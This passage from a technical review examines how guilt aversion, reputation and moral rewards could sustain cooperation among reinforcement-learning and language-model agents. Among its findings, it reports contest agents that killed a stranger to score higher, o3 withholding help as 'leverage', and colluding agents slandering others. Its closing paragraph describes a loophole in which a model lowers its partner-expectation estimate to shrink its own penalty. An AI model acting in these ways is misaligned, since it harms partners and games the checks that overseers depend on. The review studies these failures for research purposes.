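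Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest avoid the delay by comparing running totals of reward at every step. A guilt-averse agent could similarly compute a penalty whenever its action lowers its partner's expected return. But adding up these penalties would punish some fair arrangements. If two agents take turns picking apples, each falls behind during the other's turn and catches up during its own. Neither is worse off by the end, but each would have incurred guilt every time it took a turn. It would be better to base the penalty on a running total of the partner's shortfall, which the partner's later gains can cancel.

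### Seeing only part of the environment

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a large suite of games in which an agent normally sees an 11-by-11 window of squares, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. The agent may therefore miss what its partner does or receives. It also cannot be sure what its partner has seen, which makes its first-order beliefs in particular less reliable.

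De Weerd's update assumes that the partner sees everything the agent does. Suppose the agent cooperates five times, the learning speed is 0.2 and the partner's belief starts at one half. The agent concludes that its partner expects cooperation with probability 0.84. If the partner saw only two of those actions, its actual belief is 0.68. The agent overestimates what the partner expects and so incurs too much guilt if it defects.

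One remedy is to supply extra information during training. OPRE, one of three learning methods that Agapiou and colleagues tested, used other players' observations to estimate the value of a situation, but it had the lowest average score of the three. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because OPRE averaged the information about all the other players. Memory also helps in principle, and all three methods used networks that carry information from one step to the next. But a guilt-averse agent needs to remember what each partner could see, as well as its own observations.

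### Beliefs in larger groups

With more than two agents, each agent has to consider what its partners expect of one another. Von der Osten and colleagues extended De Weerd's model to include these expectations, and Nguyen and colleagues adopted the extension for Large-Island. The table gives the number of beliefs in the extended model, and the last row gives the number of ways to label every agent's policy as cooperative or uncooperative.

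| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what each other agent will do | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Beliefs about what each other agent expects from the rest | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Total for one agent | 2 | 12 | 90 |
| Total for the whole group | 4 | 48 | 900 |
| Possible combinations of labels | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

ToMAGA's first-order beliefs alone reach the same totals per agent, because they also include what each partner believes about itself.

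Storing 90 numbers is easy, but an agent that computes expected payoffs exactly also has to consider every combination counted in the last row, which is harder. If each agent has ten possible actions instead of two labels, a group of ten has ten billion combinations.

Von der Osten and colleagues reduced computation by stereotyping. Their agents averaged each other agent's last ten actions, regularly sorted the agents into one to four categories, and treated each category as a single opponent. The computation needed for each decision then depends on the number of categories rather than the size of the group.

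In groups of ten, the benefit of stereotyping depended on whether the agents knew the payoffs. First-order agents that knew them did better with more categories, while agents that had to learn them did best with everyone in one category. Two categories worked badly because the dividing line fell in the middle of the agents' usual behaviour. In a sample run with four random agents among the ten, the sorting gradually separated most of the random agents from the others.

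Stereotyping is better suited to predicting behaviour than to calculating guilt. Suppose two partners each expected a payoff of 2, but one gets 0 and the other gets 4. An agent that considers them separately incurs guilt for a let-down of 2. An agent that treats them as one group compares an expected total of 4 with an actual total of 4 and incurs none. A designer could predict behaviour by category but still track each partner's let-down separately.

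### Melting Pot and held-out partners

Agents that train together can learn habits that work only with each other. Melting Pot tests for this by pairing trained agents with partners they did not meet in training. The 2022 version has over 50 environments and more than 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, but the agents cannot retrain during the test.

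In some scenarios, the agents under test are the majority and must cope with a few strangers, while in others they are the minority and must fit in with the strangers' conventions. Agapiou and colleagues built some of the strangers by training simple behaviours and linking them with hand-written rules. One stranger in Clean Up, the suite's version of Cleanup, cleans only when other players are cleaning.

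The main score is the average return of the agents under test. Agapiou and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 was usually the score of an agent acting at random and 1 was the score of an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario. They trained each of the three methods with individual rewards and with shared rewards. Agents with individual rewards did better on average, but only agents with shared rewards did significantly better than random in Clean Up. Shared rewards also gave the best results in the suite's versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

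Rescaled scores can hide a failure to cooperate. None of the agents learned to cooperate in the suite's coin game, yet their scores looked high because the random agent did so badly there.

A 2023 contest exposed a deeper problem with the main score. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 held-out scenarios in four environments with 7 to 16 players. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. Instead of relying on learning, the winning team wrote separate rules for each environment, including ways to tell its own agents from strangers.

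In many high-scoring entries, agents cooperated with each other but not with strangers. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The score counted only the two agents' own returns, so it did not penalise the harm to the stranger. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. They also concluded that contests should rank entries separately in each environment, because the top two teams did very well in some environments and badly in others.

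Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest by estimating how well each entry handled demands such as reciprocity and following conventions. High-scoring entries had their clearest advantage in scenarios without such demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity than higher-scoring ones. The estimates are rough because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, but they agree with what Trivedi and colleagues saw in the recordings. A guilt-averse agent might have ranked lower in this contest for sparing strangers that its rivals exploited.

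The contest kept the environments the same and changed only the partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest for agents built on language models. Few of these agents did well across very different environments.

### Faster and more transparent suites

Melting Pot runs slowly, so repeating training often enough to measure reliability takes a long time. SocialJax, the 2025 suite by Guo and colleagues, has nine environments, mostly adapted from Melting Pot, that run on a graphics processor. A billion steps of its coin game take under 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours for Melting Pot with a standard training library on the same machine. Twenty such runs would take about 60 hours instead of four months.

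SocialJax also shows that a richer game can contain a different dilemma from the one it appears to model. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a small reward or mine gold with others for a larger one, which resembles a Stag Hunt. But when Guo and colleagues mixed cooperators with defectors, they found that the incentive to defect was mainly greed, because cooperators neglected the iron and left more for a defector to collect. A guilt signal strong enough to sustain cooperation in a Stag Hunt could therefore be too weak in Coop Mining.

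The number of defectors also matters. A single defector did severe damage in the open version of Harvest, but it took more than one to do so when the apples were divided between two rooms, because a defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), released in May, is a suite of 20 environments in which each agent chooses a single number that sets how much it cooperates. Explicit formulas determine the payoffs. The environments cover interdependence, trust and reputation, collective action, and reciprocity. Four of them are based on real business relationships, such as the Renault–Nissan alliance. Researchers can train the same agents on private, partly shared or fully cooperative rewards.

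This suits the early development of a guilt-averse agent. The action measures cooperation, so the agent needs no separate label, and a researcher can compare the agent's estimate of φ with the exact value. The suite's 101 policies, each with a fixed level of cooperation, could serve as simple held-out partners. Unlike Melting Pot and SocialJax, the suite would not test whether the agent can recognise cooperation from movements on a map.

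### When the rewards change

A method tuned for one set of rewards may fail when the reward values change, even if the dilemma stays the same. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* by changing the rewards during training. In different experiments, the rewards grew steadily, grew in steps, shrank towards zero, or rose and fell. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve.

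In MATE, an earlier method, agents reward each other with tokens of fixed value. The agents cooperated well while the environment's rewards stayed constant. When those rewards changed, cooperation declined in almost every test and sometimes fell below that of selfish learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in the tests, a token worth 1 is just enough to sustain cooperation, so it is too small once every payoff is doubled.

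Altmann and colleagues proposed DRIVE, which replaces the fixed token with a difference in rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the result, and both use the difference to adjust their rewards. If a defector gets 0 and a cooperator that it repeatedly exploits gets −3, the exchange swaps these payoffs, which removes the incentive to defect. The adjustment scales with the rewards.

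DRIVE kept its agents cooperating through most of the changes. Cooperation dipped when the rewards came close to zero, but it soon recovered. However, the method depends on agents reporting truthfully, and a neighbour that sends false differences can impose undeserved penalties.

Inequity aversion did badly in these tests, possibly because of its weights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Altmann and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. As in the donation game, β, the weight on the dislike of being ahead, must be above 1/3 to make cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile, but they set it to 0.05. Rescaling all the rewards does not change the threshold, so this agent would have had a reason to defect at any scale.

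Rescaling the payoffs does not change the required θ either, as long as the agent knows the current payoffs. But suppose every reward in the 40/30/20/0 Stag Hunt doubles and the agent still uses the old table. Its estimate of φ can never exceed 40, which is now what each agent gets when both trap hare, so guilt cannot remove the hare equilibrium, however large θ is.

The guilt cost γ in the evolutionary models is a fixed amount, like MATE's token. If the benefit and cost of cooperating both doubled, the cost would exceed the γ of 1.1 used earlier, and guilt would no longer deter persistent defectors.

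Altmann and colleagues let their agents keep learning as the rewards changed, so the results do not show how a fixed policy would perform in a new game. Doubling every reward would not change the behaviour of a fixed policy that does not observe rewards. Moving it from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma would be a harder test, because a habit of cooperating that was safe in the first game could be exploited in the second.

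### A staged test

If a guilt-averse agent fails in Cleanup, any of the difficulties above could be the cause. Researchers can find the cause by adding one difficulty at a time and comparing the agent with selfish and inequity-averse learners, using about 20 training runs at each stage.

1. Start with matrix games. Test the agent in the Stag Hunt and the donation game, with labels and payoffs supplied, and check that cooperation appears at roughly the values of θ that the formulas predict. Doubling every reward should make no difference.
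2. Move to grid versions, such as the hunting grid and the Coin Game, with the same θ and accurate labels. Measure greed and fear again, since the dilemma may have changed. If it has not, a drop in cooperation points to poor exploration or late penalties.
3. Remove the supplied labels. Compare agents that use accurate labels, labels from a trained network and randomly shuffled labels. If shuffled labels work just as well, the benefit does not come from accurate beliefs about the partner.
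4. Increase the group to four agents and then ten. Compare full sets of beliefs with stereotyping.
5. Freeze the agents and introduce held-out partners, first as a minority and then as a majority. Record the partners' returns too, so that agents cannot score well by harming strangers.
6. Measure exploitability by training a new selfish agent against the frozen ones. Use several learning methods, because an exploiter may fail only because it learns badly. In one Melting Pot game, an exploiter trained with one method did no better than random, while Agapiou and colleagues got strong results in the same scenarios by switching to another.

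## Applying the mechanisms to agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a prompt that describes the game and its history, then carrying out the action it writes in reply. The agent can write down its beliefs about a partner and send signals in ordinary sentences. It has also learned a great deal about promises, grudges and apologies from this writing before the game starts.

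This background makes experiments harder to interpret. A language model may cooperate because people in its training text do, or because it recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than because cooperation has raised its reward. Most experiments also leave the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. The model then adapts only through what accumulates in its prompt, and clearing the prompt erases that adaptation. Results from prompted models are therefore weak evidence about what an agent would learn from a guilt penalty.

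### Partner models written as sentences

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent on GPT-4 that guesses its partner's strategy and tests the guesses during play.

1. The model reads a record of the partner's behaviour and writes a hypothesis, such as "always defects".
2. It predicts the partner's next choice under each of its leading hypotheses.
3. Each hypothesis has a value *V*. A correct prediction scores *r* = 1 and a wrong one *r* = −1, and the agent updates *V* ← *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*).
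4. Once a hypothesis has a value above 0.7, the agent plans around it until the value drops below 0.7 again. Before that, it uses its newest hypothesis.

The third step applies exponential smoothing to explanations, as De Weerd and colleagues did to actions. A hypothesis whose score starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, and one mistake then lowers the score from 0.76 to 0.23. To average above 0.7, the hypothesis must be right more than 85% of the time. Against a tit-for-tat player, "usually cooperates" could fail this test, while "copies my last move" would pass.

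The agent faced unfamiliar partners in 30 Melting Pot scenarios. In the suite's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned more than the other language-model agents and outscored every other method in 5 of 10 scenarios, including those with tit-for-tat partners. When partners began by defecting but could be persuaded to cooperate, it defected until they changed and then cooperated. However, the reinforcement learner OPRE earned the most overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, since their agent often crossed the map for items it could have found nearby. The agent's weights never changed, and its prompt had to explain the rules of the game.

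These hypotheses are zero-order beliefs because they concern what the partner will do. A guilt-averse version would also need hypotheses such as "my partner expects me to share", which are harder to score because behaviour reveals expectations only indirectly. A partner that uses language could state its expectation, but it could exaggerate this as easily as it could exaggerate a display of disappointment.

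*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking a model to reason about minds changes how it bargains. In its ultimatum game, a proposer suggested how to split $10 and a responder accepted or refused. After a refusal the proposer tried again, and after five refusals both got nothing. Prompts told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also told it to answer without reasoning, to reason step by step, or to reason about its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. The paper calls reasoning about oneself "zero-order" and reasoning about the other player "first-order", so its labels do not match De Weerd's.

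Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games without any training. The main measure was how far an agent's share lay from what a greedy, fair or selfless person would be expected to propose or accept. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, proposers' average deviation was 0.16 lower when they reasoned about the other player and 0.14 lower when they did not reason at all, so theory of mind added almost nothing over answering directly. Responders accepted the most human-like offers when they reasoned about both players. But most of the differences between reasoning methods disappeared when Yadav and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for similarities between related games.

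The instructed dispositions had clearer effects, but the models did not follow them fully. Greedy proposers described nearly all their opening offers as greedy, yet settled for 60–64% of the money on average, when the expected share was at least 70%. In a small follow-up with newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 was instructed to be greedy but offered an even split to fair and greedy responders, and kept about 90% only when the responder was selfless. Telling a model to feel guilty would probably be just as imprecise because, unlike θ, the instruction would not set how much payoff the model gives up.

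Written beliefs are also hard to check. Three of the researchers and GPT-4o judged whether samples of the agents' reasoning matched the agents' assigned dispositions. The researchers agreed only weakly with one another, and GPT-4o's judgements of responders' reasoning had almost no correlation with theirs (0.03). GPT-4o tended to approve reasoning that led to a suitable action, even when the steps did not follow.

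### Gossip in place of reputation scores

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a gossip system called ALIGN. They tested it in a donation game in which no two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

1. The donor read a public log of gossip and its own private memory, then decided whether to help.
2. Only the recipient saw the decision. It posted a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism.
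3. Every agent could read the message and use it when deciding whether to help that donor later.

Zhu and colleagues prompted the agents to pursue their own long-term payoff and did not change any model's weights. They proved that without gossip, selfish agents in this game should always defect. With gossip and no known final round, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not establish which equilibrium the models would reach.

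| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, but the reported reputation scores imply that each agent made only four donation decisions. The averages for Qwen3 and Gemini also hide large differences between the five runs. Their standard errors are so large that most runs must have ended close to full cooperation or full defection.

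The system coped with some dishonesty. When one agent always defected and said nothing, the others helped it less and less as complaints accumulated. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

Replacing ALIGN's messages with a 0 or a 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the prompt explained that 1 was good. The Q-learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues had the same problem because they had to settle on what the labels meant. Language models avoid this problem when they exchange sentences because they have already learned from their training text what a sentence of praise means. A reinforcement learner starting from scratch would not have this advantage, so ALIGN's success does not show that such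 a learner could invent a gossip system.

### Whether stronger reasoning helps

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering cooperated less in public goods games. In these games, each player decides how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. The prompted agents could choose between groups with and without punishment. When agents failed to cooperate, their reasoning tended to be about how to maximise their own payoff.

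Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives, not inherently less cooperative. Their four reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, when helping could not benefit them. With gossip, they averaged 85% cooperation, compared with 87% for the four chat models. In games with a known last round, where defection is the only equilibrium, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the cleanest comparison because it ran with its thinking mode both off and on. Gossip raised its cooperation from zero to nearly full in both modes, so in that game the incentive mattered far more than the extra reasoning.

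The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by de Melo and colleagues does not show a general decline either. GPT-4o cooperated in 43% of rounds and the newer GPT-5.2 in 54%, while Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.6 both cooperated in 57%. The newer models also understood the payoffs better. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and the newer ones always did.

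Even so, the newer models differed in the last round, when defection could no longer bring retaliation. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation. An average over 20 rounds would hide this difference, which a partner could exploit if it knew which model it faced. Reasoning alone may not explain the changes between generations, because the newer models also had different training data and safety training. All of them were only prompted, and their scripted partners never adapted.

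Incentives do not explain every failure. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied prompted agents that shared an objective and could help each other without any loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini still withheld help and treated it as something to trade, although the environment had no market. o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld help deliberately, but its groups did badly because it was not competent at the task. A low group score can therefore come from unwillingness to help or inability to do the task, and only unwillingness calls for a guilt penalty.

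A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In one of the dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, prompted to answer without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round, 59% with ten rounds and 25% with eighty. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds it saw. Each figure averages only three runs, and for some figures the runs varied widely, but the difference between the models is large. Reciprocity requires memory, but a prompted model given more history may not use it to sustain cooperation.

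### Displaying, prompting and steering an emotion

An experimenter can show a language model its partner's emotion, tell the model to feel an emotion, or alter its internal calculations, all without changing the model's weights.

De Melo and colleagues showed the model a picture of its partner's face, without a caption, after each round. A partner with cooperative expressions smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the model, while one with competitive expressions did the reverse. In an analysis that pooled the three older models with human players, the cooperation rate was 55% with cooperative expressions and 44% with competitive ones. Among the newer models, only Gemini 3 showed a significant overall effect, and it was small.

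The newer models could still interpret the faces. In one game, Claude 4.6 described its partner's regret after a defection as encouraging, but defected anyway to discourage further exploitation. In another, after exploiting its partner, it wrote that it would now cooperate, partly to signal remorse. This explanation sounds like guilt, but it may not reflect what produced the choice, and the experiment did not lower the model's reward for defecting.

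Prompting an emotion can be as simple as adding "you feel angry" to the instructions. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, considered such phrases a poor substitute for real emotional evidence and used activation steering instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers collected these while models read descriptions of events that had made people feel angry, happy, afraid, disgusted, sad or surprised. For each emotion, they found a direction **s** that separated its texts from the others. They then added it to the activations **h** in the middle third of the layers while the model made its choice:

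**h** ← **h** + α**s**

where α sets the strength of the steering. Guilt was not one of the six emotions.

The models made decisions in seven kinds of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. One score measured how far steering moved a decision in any direction, as a share of the possible range. In a yes-or-no choice, a score of 0.3 means 30% of decisions flipped. A second score counted movement as positive if it was in the direction expected from research on people, and negative if it was in the opposite direction.

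Steering changed many decisions, but seldom in a consistently human way. With step-by-step reasoning, models' average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.39 for how much decisions changed, but only from about zero to 0.07 for the net shift towards human behaviour. Random directions changed decisions about as much as emotional ones, so much of the change came from disturbing the model, whatever the emotion. For Llama-3.2-1B, the score for changed decisions was 0.39 with emotional directions and 0.40 with random ones, though only the emotional directions produced a net shift towards human behaviour (0.06 compared with 0.01).

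The effects also depended on the model and the task. Step-by-step reasoning made 18 of 23 models more sensitive to steering on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it raised the first score from 0.10 to 0.19 for Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 0.39 to 0.19 for Gemma-3-4B. Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models at a single layer and asked them to name their emotion. Steering made fear the most likely answer in at most 7 of 88 layers, compared with 29 for anger. A designer could use the same method to look for a guilt direction, but would have to show that it has a larger effect than a random direction and that it makes a model repair harm, not just change its choices.

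### Training on a moral reward

Training can build a disposition into a model's weights, so that it does not depend on a reminder in the prompt. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) prompted models with an explicit moral context in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, and found that they still often abandoned moral conduct when it reduced their payoffs.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, come closest to training a language model on guilt. They used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train Gemma2-2b, a small open model. One of their rewards penalised the agent for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round.

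In the donation game used earlier, defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating. If the agent receives its game payoff minus this penalty, a penalty above 1 makes cooperating better after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, there is no penalty, so defecting is still better. The agent therefore plays tit-for-tat, and a constant defector can exploit it only briefly. The rule resembles social guilt, with the advantage that the agent knows before it acts whether the penalty applies. If the penalty is the agent's entire reward, however, both actions score zero after a defection, so training gives the agent no reason to protect itself from a defector.

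Tennant and colleagues also found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn selfish play from earlier training, and that the new behaviour carried over to four other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to show real generalisation. It instead applies reinforcement learning to the model's moral reasoning as well as its final choice.

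*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o to reproduce the best choices in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, calculated for a selfish player and for a moral one. The moral player cares partly about what would happen if everyone acted as it does, much like the introspective agents of Anastassacos and colleagues. Training changed the model's weights, but the model learned by copying the calculated choices and did not discover through play that cooperation was worthwhile.

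*Pedagogical Games* (2026) provides more recent evidence of transfer. It trained models with explicit moral rewards in purely numerical games, which reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the models had trained on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited their ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs did not transfer. Work on guilt has mostly used pairs, so its results may not transfer either.

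None of these rewards depends on what a partner expected, so they penalise an agent for breaking a rule but not for letting a partner down. A designer could add guilt aversion by having the language model write an estimate of the payoff its partner expects, then penalising the model for any shortfall in what the partner receives. But if training also adjusted the model that writes the estimate, it could reduce the penalty by lowering the estimate, which is the same loophole as in ToMAGA. A separate model with fixed weights could make the estimate instead, and the designer could check it against what partners later do.
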